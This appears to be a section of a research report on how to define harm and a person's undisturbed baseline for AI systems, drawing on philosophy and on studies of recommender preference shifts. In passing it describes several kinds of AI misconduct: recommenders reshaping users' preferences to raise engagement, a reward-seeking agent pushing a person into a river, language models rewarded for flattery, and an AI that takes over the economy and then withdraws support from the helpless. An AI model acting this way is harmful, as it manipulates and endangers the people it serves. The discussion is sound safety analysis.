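Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which a person can count as harmed. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. When testing for causation, they allow some facts to be held as they actually were. In the Batman case, they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him and remove the heart attack. He then survives, so the heart attack counts as harmful.

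This also helps with the patient whose illness advances. Beckers and colleagues consider surgery that can bring only temporary relief. The patient ends up below the default of good health, but no alternative would have been better, so successful surgery isn't harm. In the prisoner's case, on the simplest model, neither layer of concrete causes the confinement by itself, because taking away either one leaves the other. The two layers together cause it, and each is part of the cause. If the default is freedom, the AI that poured the second layer has contributed to a harm even though it made no difference, which seems closer to the truth than Dalrymple's verdict.

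The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its way and steers into a safety fence. This injures its driver, Bob, but a collision would have hurt him far worse. On a scale where the collision rates 0, his injury 0.5 and an escape without injury 1, the car harmed Bob if the default is 1. It didn't "strictly" harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, because that would have been worse. But Bob believes he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If alerting him was a real option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

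Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for the default either. They suggest that a waiter in the United States who gets no tip is harmed, because waiters there almost always get tips and depend on them. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the waiter is not harmed. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets people see exactly where they disagree, for instance about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed them.

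The two groups criticise each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is standard treatment, a doctor who gives it and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that one can compare the treatment with no treatment instead. They object in turn that a default level of well-being hides harms that somebody else repairs. If a thief empties Bob's account and a colleague replaces the money, Bob is back at the default, so the theft counts as harmless. This second objection is more serious for boundaries, because a violation can leave a person's condition as it was, as a secret injection of saline does, and then it doesn't show up in their level of well-being.

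### Sovereignty and agreements

Lakin noticed that Richens and colleagues had left the default open, and proposed in a comment on Critch's series that boundaries could supply it. Lakin starts from the claim that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. No one can control another person's actions or observe their experience. Lakin calls this individual sovereignty and takes it as the default. Agreements then add a limited number of duties. Lakin tentatively suggests that individual sovereignty and agreements together may fully determine moral defaults.

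The doctor and the passer-by are the best cases for this proposal. In the treatment example, a patient dies untreated, and treatment 1 would have had a 60% chance of curing them. If the doctor agreed to treat patients, the default is treatment 1 and the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.6. The passer-by made no such agreement, so the default is no treatment and the harm is 0. The patient and the inaction are the same in both cases, so the agreement explains the difference.

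In some countries the law requires passers-by to help. Lakin answers that people agree to such laws by living in the society. This gives up much of the proposal's appeal, because an observer could in principle check whether somebody signed a contract, but not whether they consented by failing to emigrate. It would also mean that residents of a badly run country have agreed to all its laws. If the law allowed care homes to lock their residents in, for example, those residents would count as having agreed to it.

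The child is an even harder case because she is too young to sign an agreement. If she is sovereign, the AI must let her skip every lesson, but if her parents may agree on her behalf, her own sovereignty is no longer the default. Someone has to decide at what age her sovereignty begins and what her parents may agree to. The same problem arises with an unconscious patient or a resident with severe dementia.

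A deeper difficulty is that the argument begins with the fact that people mostly can't control each other's muscles and thoughts, which is why it makes sense for them to mind their own business. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to control both. The resident's sovereignty over their own jaw would then have to be a rule the AI follows rather than a limit on what it can do. Most people would accept such a rule for adults, but it is a moral position, close to Nozick's, and observing who controls what doesn't establish it.

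### What did the resident expect?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed another baseline in an exchange with Krakovna about what people find impactful. It compares an agent's behaviour with what the affected person expected the agent to do. If a stranger steps on your foot or steals your wallet, this baseline gives the same answer as a stepwise inaction baseline, since you expected the stranger to do neither.

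An inaction baseline and Shah's standard give different results for driving. If inaction means that the other drivers suddenly stop controlling their cars, then everyone who drives normally has a huge impact on you, because they are constantly saving you from a pile-up. By Shah's standard their impact is about zero, because you expected them to drive normally. Krakovna replied that inaction could mean that they never left the garage. Shah answered that the baseline would then be an empty road, and every other car would have an impact on you because you couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour.

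Krakovna pointed out that an expectation is also a counterfactual and hard to obtain from people. For example, someone may feel surprised by a friend's behaviour and also think they should have expected it. Shah agreed that it is unclear how to code the idea, and meant it as an account of what feels impactful, not as a penalty for AI systems.

Using people's expectations as the standard for boundaries would be dangerous, because the constrained agent can influence them. If a robot announces every morning that it will lock the door at six, people soon expect the door to be locked. By this standard, the prisoner who expects to stay in the cell loses nothing from the second layer, and a patient who has learned to expect neglect is not wronged by it.

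Using expectation as the baseline can also protect too much. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's use of the normal and expected course of events. A merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before, but this is a poorer offer, not a threat. Similarly, a robot that stops baking a cake every Sunday disappoints the resident but doesn't violate anything, unless the resident had bought a weekly cake service.

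### The fallback in a negotiation

Critch's series began with a similar problem. *«Boundaries», Part 1* points out that utility has no natural zero. In the standard theory of rational choice, adding the same constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change what they prefer, so their preferences alone don't determine which outcome counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Bargaining theory uses the disagreement point, or fallback, as its zero.

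John Nash's bargaining solution shows how much depends on it. The solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get and d₁ and d₂ are what they fall back on. Suppose two neighbours could save $100 between them by sharing a boiler, and utility is simply money. If both would otherwise go home with nothing gained or lost, each gets $50. Now suppose one of them can threaten to block the other's drive if the talks fail, which would cost the other $40. The fallbacks are then 0 and −40, and the solution gives the one making the threat $70 and the other $30.

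Nash recognised in 1953 that behaviour during the talks can change the fallback. To address this, Critch looks for protections that already exist. If each side has a physically strong boundary, its fallback is to withdraw behind that boundary and use its own resources. If not, a social convention may protect the boundary. Failing that, one can ask whether both sides, behind a "veil of ignorance" about which side they would be on, would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries.

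Critch labels this part as research ideas and derives no fallback for a particular case. One commenter suggests that the fallback may itself be negotiable. If one set of boundaries doesn't hold, the parties escalate and negotiate again from a tighter, less comfortable set.

The method works best for protected agents who already have a good fallback, and these agents need it least. A neighbour with a sound front door and a reliable police force has one. The prisoner can only withdraw to the cell, and the resident can't end a dispute with the care robot by going home, because the robot is already there. Both would have to rely on the veil of ignorance, meaning what people would agree to in conditions that never occur. That is a theory of fairness, and a good one may well give the prisoner a claim to freedom, but the claim wouldn't come from the boundary itself.

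### Facts, values and law

Rights and agreements are the only candidate that explicitly invokes law or morality, but the others need some of it too. To use an inaction baseline, a designer must decide what counts as a loss to the person. For example, an AI tutor that replaces an hour of piano with an hour of chess leaves the child better at chess and worse at piano. Typical conditions require a comparison group, and a decision rule requires a view about which changes to that rule count as growth. An expectation is a fact about someone's mind, but anyone who wants to ignore a neglected patient's expectations has to decide which expectations are reasonable.

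Even so, disputes under an inaction baseline are mostly about predictions, such as whether the rescuers would have come on Friday. An AI company can test these in a simulation, at least in simple cases. If the baseline is rights, two people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the passer-by harmed the patient. The company would then need a law, a contract or some public decision to settle the question.

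A standard that leaves out rights altogether will miss some wrongs. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagines someone who tries to hurt Steve by creating minds he would care about and making them suffer, without ever letting him find out. Steve's body, thoughts and decisions stay unchanged, so only a standard that gives Steve, or those minds, a claim against such treatment could count it as a wrong. Another commenter suspects that every precise definition of a boundary will either allow easy ways to torture or destroy the person inside, or be so wide that others have to cross it all the time. In the second case, the commenter argues, only implied consent would separate acceptable crossings from unacceptable ones.

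It may help to use more than one baseline to define the undisturbed state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a well-known book on coercion, held that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue. For a robot, one could use rights and agreements to decide what the protected person should have, and an inaction baseline to decide whether the robot took it away. As an exception to the inaction baseline, a harm would still count against the robot if something else would have caused it anyway. An AI builder would then have to refuse to pour the second layer of concrete around someone whom kidnappers had walled in, because that person is entitled to leave and the concrete would help to stop them. It would have to break down the first wall only if a law or an agreement required it to.

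## What if the system has already changed the protected agent or made it dependent?

A care robot that has lived with a resident for a year has probably changed them, which makes it harder to say what the resident would be like without it. In an example invented for this report, a number from 0 to 1 measures how strongly the resident prefers an evening with the robot to an evening with friends. The number is 0.2 when the robot arrives and would stay there without the robot. Because the robot is good company, the number rises by 0.01 a week. A rule forbids the robot to shift the resident's preferences by more than 0.02.

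If the rule compares each week with the week before, the shift never exceeds half the limit. But after 50 weeks the number is 0.7, so a resident who used to prefer their friends now prefers the robot, and the total shift of 0.5 is 25 times the limit. If the rule compares the resident with the person they would have been without the robot, the shift reaches the limit of 0.02 in week 2 and exceeds it in week 3. A stepwise inaction baseline gives the same result as the weekly comparison, because it includes every earlier shift in its starting point.

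Keeping a running total of violations doesn't help, because no week contains one. A much stricter weekly limit of 0.0004 would hold the 50-week total to 0.02, but a good conversation about a film can change someone's taste by more than the weekly limit in one evening. The designer could add up the shifts instead. If the sum ignores direction, a robot that moves the number up one week and down the next breaks the limit in week 3, though the resident has hardly changed. If upward and downward shifts cancel, the robot can offset one manipulation with another.

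### What a fixed reference costs

Comparing the resident with who they were on the first day would catch the drift, but it would also count ordinary growth as disturbance. Suppose the resident joins a choir and makes friends there, and the number falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The robot had no part in this, but if it must keep the number close to 0.2, it has a reason to talk the resident out of the choir. The comparison can also miss real influence. If the robot's company keeps the resident at home and they never join the choir, the number stays at 0.2 and the comparison shows no change.

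Life without the robot is a better reference in both cases, but someone has to forecast it. Suppose the forecast picks up a new error of about 0.01 each week, in a random direction. The typical total error then grows with the square root of the number of weeks. It reaches the limit of 0.02 after four weeks and 0.07 after 50. A shift of 0.5 would still stand out after a year. After 20 years the typical error would be about 0.32, and nobody could say with much confidence what the robot had done.

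A manufacturer could learn more by placing robots in 100 homes chosen at random from 200. If residents' preferences otherwise drift by about 0.2 a year, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. An average shift of 0.5 would be obvious, though one of 0.02 would not. But the comparison wouldn't show what any particular resident would have been like without a robot, and it ends once every home has one.

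### Preferences under a random feed

Some researchers have tried to estimate this missing history for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see. A recommender that optimizes for long-term engagement can increase it by changing users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares the shifts that a recommender causes with "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes in the preferences of someone who could see and digest all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use someone whose feed shows items at random.

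The estimate starts with records of what a recommender showed people and what they picked. These records don't include preferences, so Carroll and colleagues assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. They then train a neural network to infer preferences that would explain the recorded choices. To predict what users would prefer and choose with a random feed, they run a simulation one step at a time. At each step, the program shows random items, the network predicts the user's preferences and choice, and the program adds that choice to the history for the next step.

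The distance between the two courses of life is

D = Σ E[engagement(item; actual preferences) − engagement(item; natural preferences)]

where the sum runs over the items that the user picked from the actual feed. Suppose a feed turns a keen gardener into a gambler who picks betting videos. The gambler finds those videos engaging and the gardener would not have, so D is large.

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. They used 10,000 histories of ten steps each, 7,500 of them for training. The users began with similar preferences, and the simulation included regions of preference in which people choose more predictably, which created an incentive for a recommender to move users there. The penalised systems were rewarded equally for engagement under the users' actual, initial and natural preferences. The table shows the results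 for systems trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

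The long-term recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement, but it did so with content that the users' natural selves would have disliked on balance. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

When the researchers trained the systems on the learned model of users instead, the penalised system again did far better. The learned model ranked the systems correctly, but its scores could be badly wrong. It scored the unpenalised long-term recommender at 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. A designer can use such a model to choose the less manipulative of two systems, but not to enforce a limit of 0.02.

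A random feed is also an odd choice of natural baseline. In the simulation, it shifted the users too, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. Its content depends on the catalogue, so if most of the available videos are about football, most of the feed will be too. The records may also begin with people whom earlier recommenders had already changed. For the care robot, the equivalent baseline would be a robot that talks about randomly chosen subjects, which is a strange substitute for having no robot.

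### An agent with no reason to change anyone

A designer can remove the agent's incentive to change a person instead of penalising the changes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for parts of the world it calls "delicate", where good states are hard to specify and deliberate action can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs might be an example.

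Their path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action, while everything else responded to the agent's real action. Because this score leaves out whatever the agent gains by changing the delicate part, the agent has no incentive to change it.

In the simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water to collect the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, the person's position is delicate, so the agent's score is calculated as if the person were still on the path after the push. Pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

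The designer still has to estimate how the delicate part would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how that part of the world usually changes, or assuming that it stays as it is. In their general scheme, each estimate starts from the situation at the time of the decision. If the person is already in the river, that counts as the natural state, and the agent takes the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then benefited, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

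Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent should adapt to changes that it didn't seek. But it has the same problem as the weekly comparison. A robot that has accidentally made the resident lonely may then sell them more of its companionship, because the loneliness is now part of the starting point. The objective gives the robot no reason to help the resident get their friends back.

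Removing the incentive may not stop the drift either. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten topics, in which people grew more interested in whatever they saw. All three ways of estimating the natural state slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if a person's preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. The care robot may fail this condition. If the resident comes to prefer its company simply because it is there every evening, the shift of 0.5 can happen without any incentive.

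### Which version of the person should count?

Even if we knew exactly how life would go without the robot, we still wouldn't know whose wishes it should follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assuming that the way people's preferences change is known. In their model, each version of a person has a reward function that scores everything the AI might do. The person's "natural reward evolution" is the probability distribution over the sequences of reward functions they would go through if the AI always did nothing. The AI influences the person if its policy leads to a different distribution. These distributions are calculated from the model, not estimated from data.

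In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive.

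Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences works if the AI meets him before his conversion. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he happens to recover, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob asks for more of the same. The care robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on whether the designer records the resident's wishes on the first day or in week 50.

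Natural evolution has a similar weakness. Bob recovers when the AI leaves him alone, but a resident's tastes may not change back. If the designer starts the model in week 50, the "natural" resident is someone who prefers the robot to their friends. The designer has to start the model before the robot arrives, which requires a history that may be lost.

Even an AI that correctly identifies someone's natural preferences can disturb that person by following them. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but as a poet he would be miserable and would rate each step of that life at −10. If nobody influenced him, he would never find this out and would go on wanting to be a poet. An AI that follows those natural preferences would therefore make him a poet and keep him one.

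Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. One forbids any departure from the natural evolution of the person's preferences, and in most of their examples this means the AI can do nothing. Another permits influence only if every version of the person likes the result at least as much as inaction. For Bob, that again means doing nothing. Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem, because a short-sighted recommender will use clickbait that later makes the user trust it less. Carroll and colleagues also liken the usual training of language models on human feedback to judging by a person's final preferences. People rate an answer after reading it, which can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

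We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the AI's influence look desirable. Suppose the robot offers physiotherapy that the resident hates at first and values later. The ratings could match Bob's exactly, yet many people would want the robot to encourage the resident to continue.

The requirement that every version of the person prefer the AI's policy to inaction also gives the least protection when the person depends on the AI and most needs protecting. Once the resident depends on the robot for food, inaction means starvation. Every version of the resident would prefer bad food and rough treatment to starving, so a policy of bad food and rough treatment would meet the requirement.

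### When the support stops

A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) describes a civilisation-wide case of this dependence. In the scenario, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then suddenly stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The commenter argues that the AI would have respected everyone's boundaries and still committed an evil act.

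Under Dalrymple's definition, stopping pierces no boundary if the alternative is to do nothing, just as withholding a cure pierces none. A stepwise inaction baseline gives the same answer. But an initial inaction baseline counts the deaths as a loss, because people would have kept running their own farms if the AI had never acted.

Lakin replies that breaking an agreement is a kind of theft. If Alice makes Bob a promise, he plans his future around it. If she then withdraws it on terms they never agreed to, she takes something from him. An AI that promised to support people and then stopped would be doing the same to them.

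This covers an AI that promised to continue, but not one that promised nothing, or one that honoured a ten-year contract and stopped the day after it ended. People could still lose the ability to farm in those ten years. Lakin's reason is that Bob changed his plans, and people also change their plans around a service that has never failed. But if that alone created a duty, no shop could close without wronging its regular customers. A better rule would depend on whether people can replace the service in time. If training new farmers takes two years and the stores hold food for three months, a week's notice is almost useless, even if the contract allowed it.

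### Whose aid was it, and who caused the need?

Philosophers have discussed withdrawn support mostly in medical cases. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks for factual criteria that separate killing from letting die when someone removes life-saving aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, removing aid counts as letting die on this account if the person who removes it also provided it, and the aid either needs more from them to continue or isn't yet working. Otherwise, removing it counts as killing.

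In one of McMahan's cases, an accountant misunderstands a client and is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save people in a poor village. If the client phones to stop the payment, the client lets the villagers die. In another case, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building. An enemy of the jumper pulls the net away, and in doing so kills the jumper.

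On these three points, the AI that stops running the economy looks more like the client. It provided the aid, and the aid needs its continuing work. But ownership also matters. If the people own the farms and the AI only manages them, it withdraws its own labour when it stops. If it also locks the gates or deletes the operating instructions, it takes away something it never owned, like the enemy with the net.

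*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu, 2005) quotes another condition from McMahan's 1993 account, that the agent must not have caused the need for aid. McMahan later relaxed this condition. If you infect someone, keep them alive through a connection to your own body and then disconnect yourself, the disconnection only lets them die, but it also allows your earlier act of infecting them to become a killing. On this view, the AI's worst act may have been the takeover that left people helpless, even though nobody died until the AI stopped helping them.

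Suppose four residents will go hungry if the robot stops cooking today, because nobody else is available at short notice. Their present condition is the same, but their histories differ:

| Why the resident depends on the robot | Worse off than if the robot had never come? | Did the robot cause the need? |
|---|---|---|
| They never could cook, and nobody else would have helped | No | No |
| They never could cook, and their paid carer left when the robot came | Yes | In part |
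| They used to cook, but lost the skill while the robot did it | Yes | Yes |
| They lost the skill in the same way, but a later stroke would have stopped them cooking anyway, and nobody else would have helped | No | Yes |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the last case shows no loss, although the robot caused the resident's dependence before the stroke. A designer who wants to hold the robot responsible for that dependence needs a record of how the resident lost the skill, as well as a forecast of the resident's life without the robot.

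Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan's criteria aren't purely factual, because someone has to decide which resources properly belong to the provider. They propose a simpler test. You allow an outcome if it would have happened had you made no decision, and you cause it if your decision changed the outcome. By this test, removing a patient's feeding tube causes death, while not hanging up the next bag of food only allows it.

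For an AI, the result of this test can depend on a detail of the software. If the farms run until they receive a stop command, the AI causes the deaths by sending it. If they need a new command every morning, the AI lets people die by not sending one. Persson and Savulescu don't think the distinction between killing and letting die matters morally, and this example supports their view. A safety rule should treat both cases the same way.

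One of their medical cases is closer to the lost cooking skill. A machine gives a dying patient a drug, and the patient's body adapts to it so much that stopping it causes a fatal shock. Persson and Savulescu call switching off the machine killing, because the patient dies of the withdrawal and not of the original disease. People who farmed for themselves before the AI arrived are in a similar position. If the AI stopped helping, they would go hungry because they had adapted to its help, not because it had been holding off an earlier hunger. Persson and Savulescu add that even this kind of withdrawal can be permissible, for instance if the patient would permanently lose consciousness at the same moment anyway.

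The philosopher Jason Hanna's cases, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that an AI owes more to people it has made dependent than to strangers, but that there are limits on what it may do to help them. Someone who poisoned a teapot this morning must warn the person about to drink from it, even if they could save five strangers from drowning instead. But they may not drive over an unconscious person on a narrow road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. By analogy, the AI should feed the people whose farming it displaced before it feeds a larger number whose hunger it didn't cause, but it may not kill anyone to do so. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* report Hanna's view that it is hard to justify placing the failure to prevent a harm one has set in motion between doing harm and merely allowing it. Arguments that this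 failure is worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm. Arguments that it is less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than merely allowing it.

A designer can reduce the problem by checking for dependence early. The robot could ask the resident to cook one evening a week while it stands by. If the resident manages in March and struggles in June, the designer has observed, rather than predicted, something about how the resident would live without the robot. The robot can then hand back some of the cooking while the resident still remembers how to do it. The resident might prefer not to cook, and a competent adult may choose to depend on a machine. But they can make that choice properly only if someone tells them that they are losing the skill and what would happen if the robot stopped.
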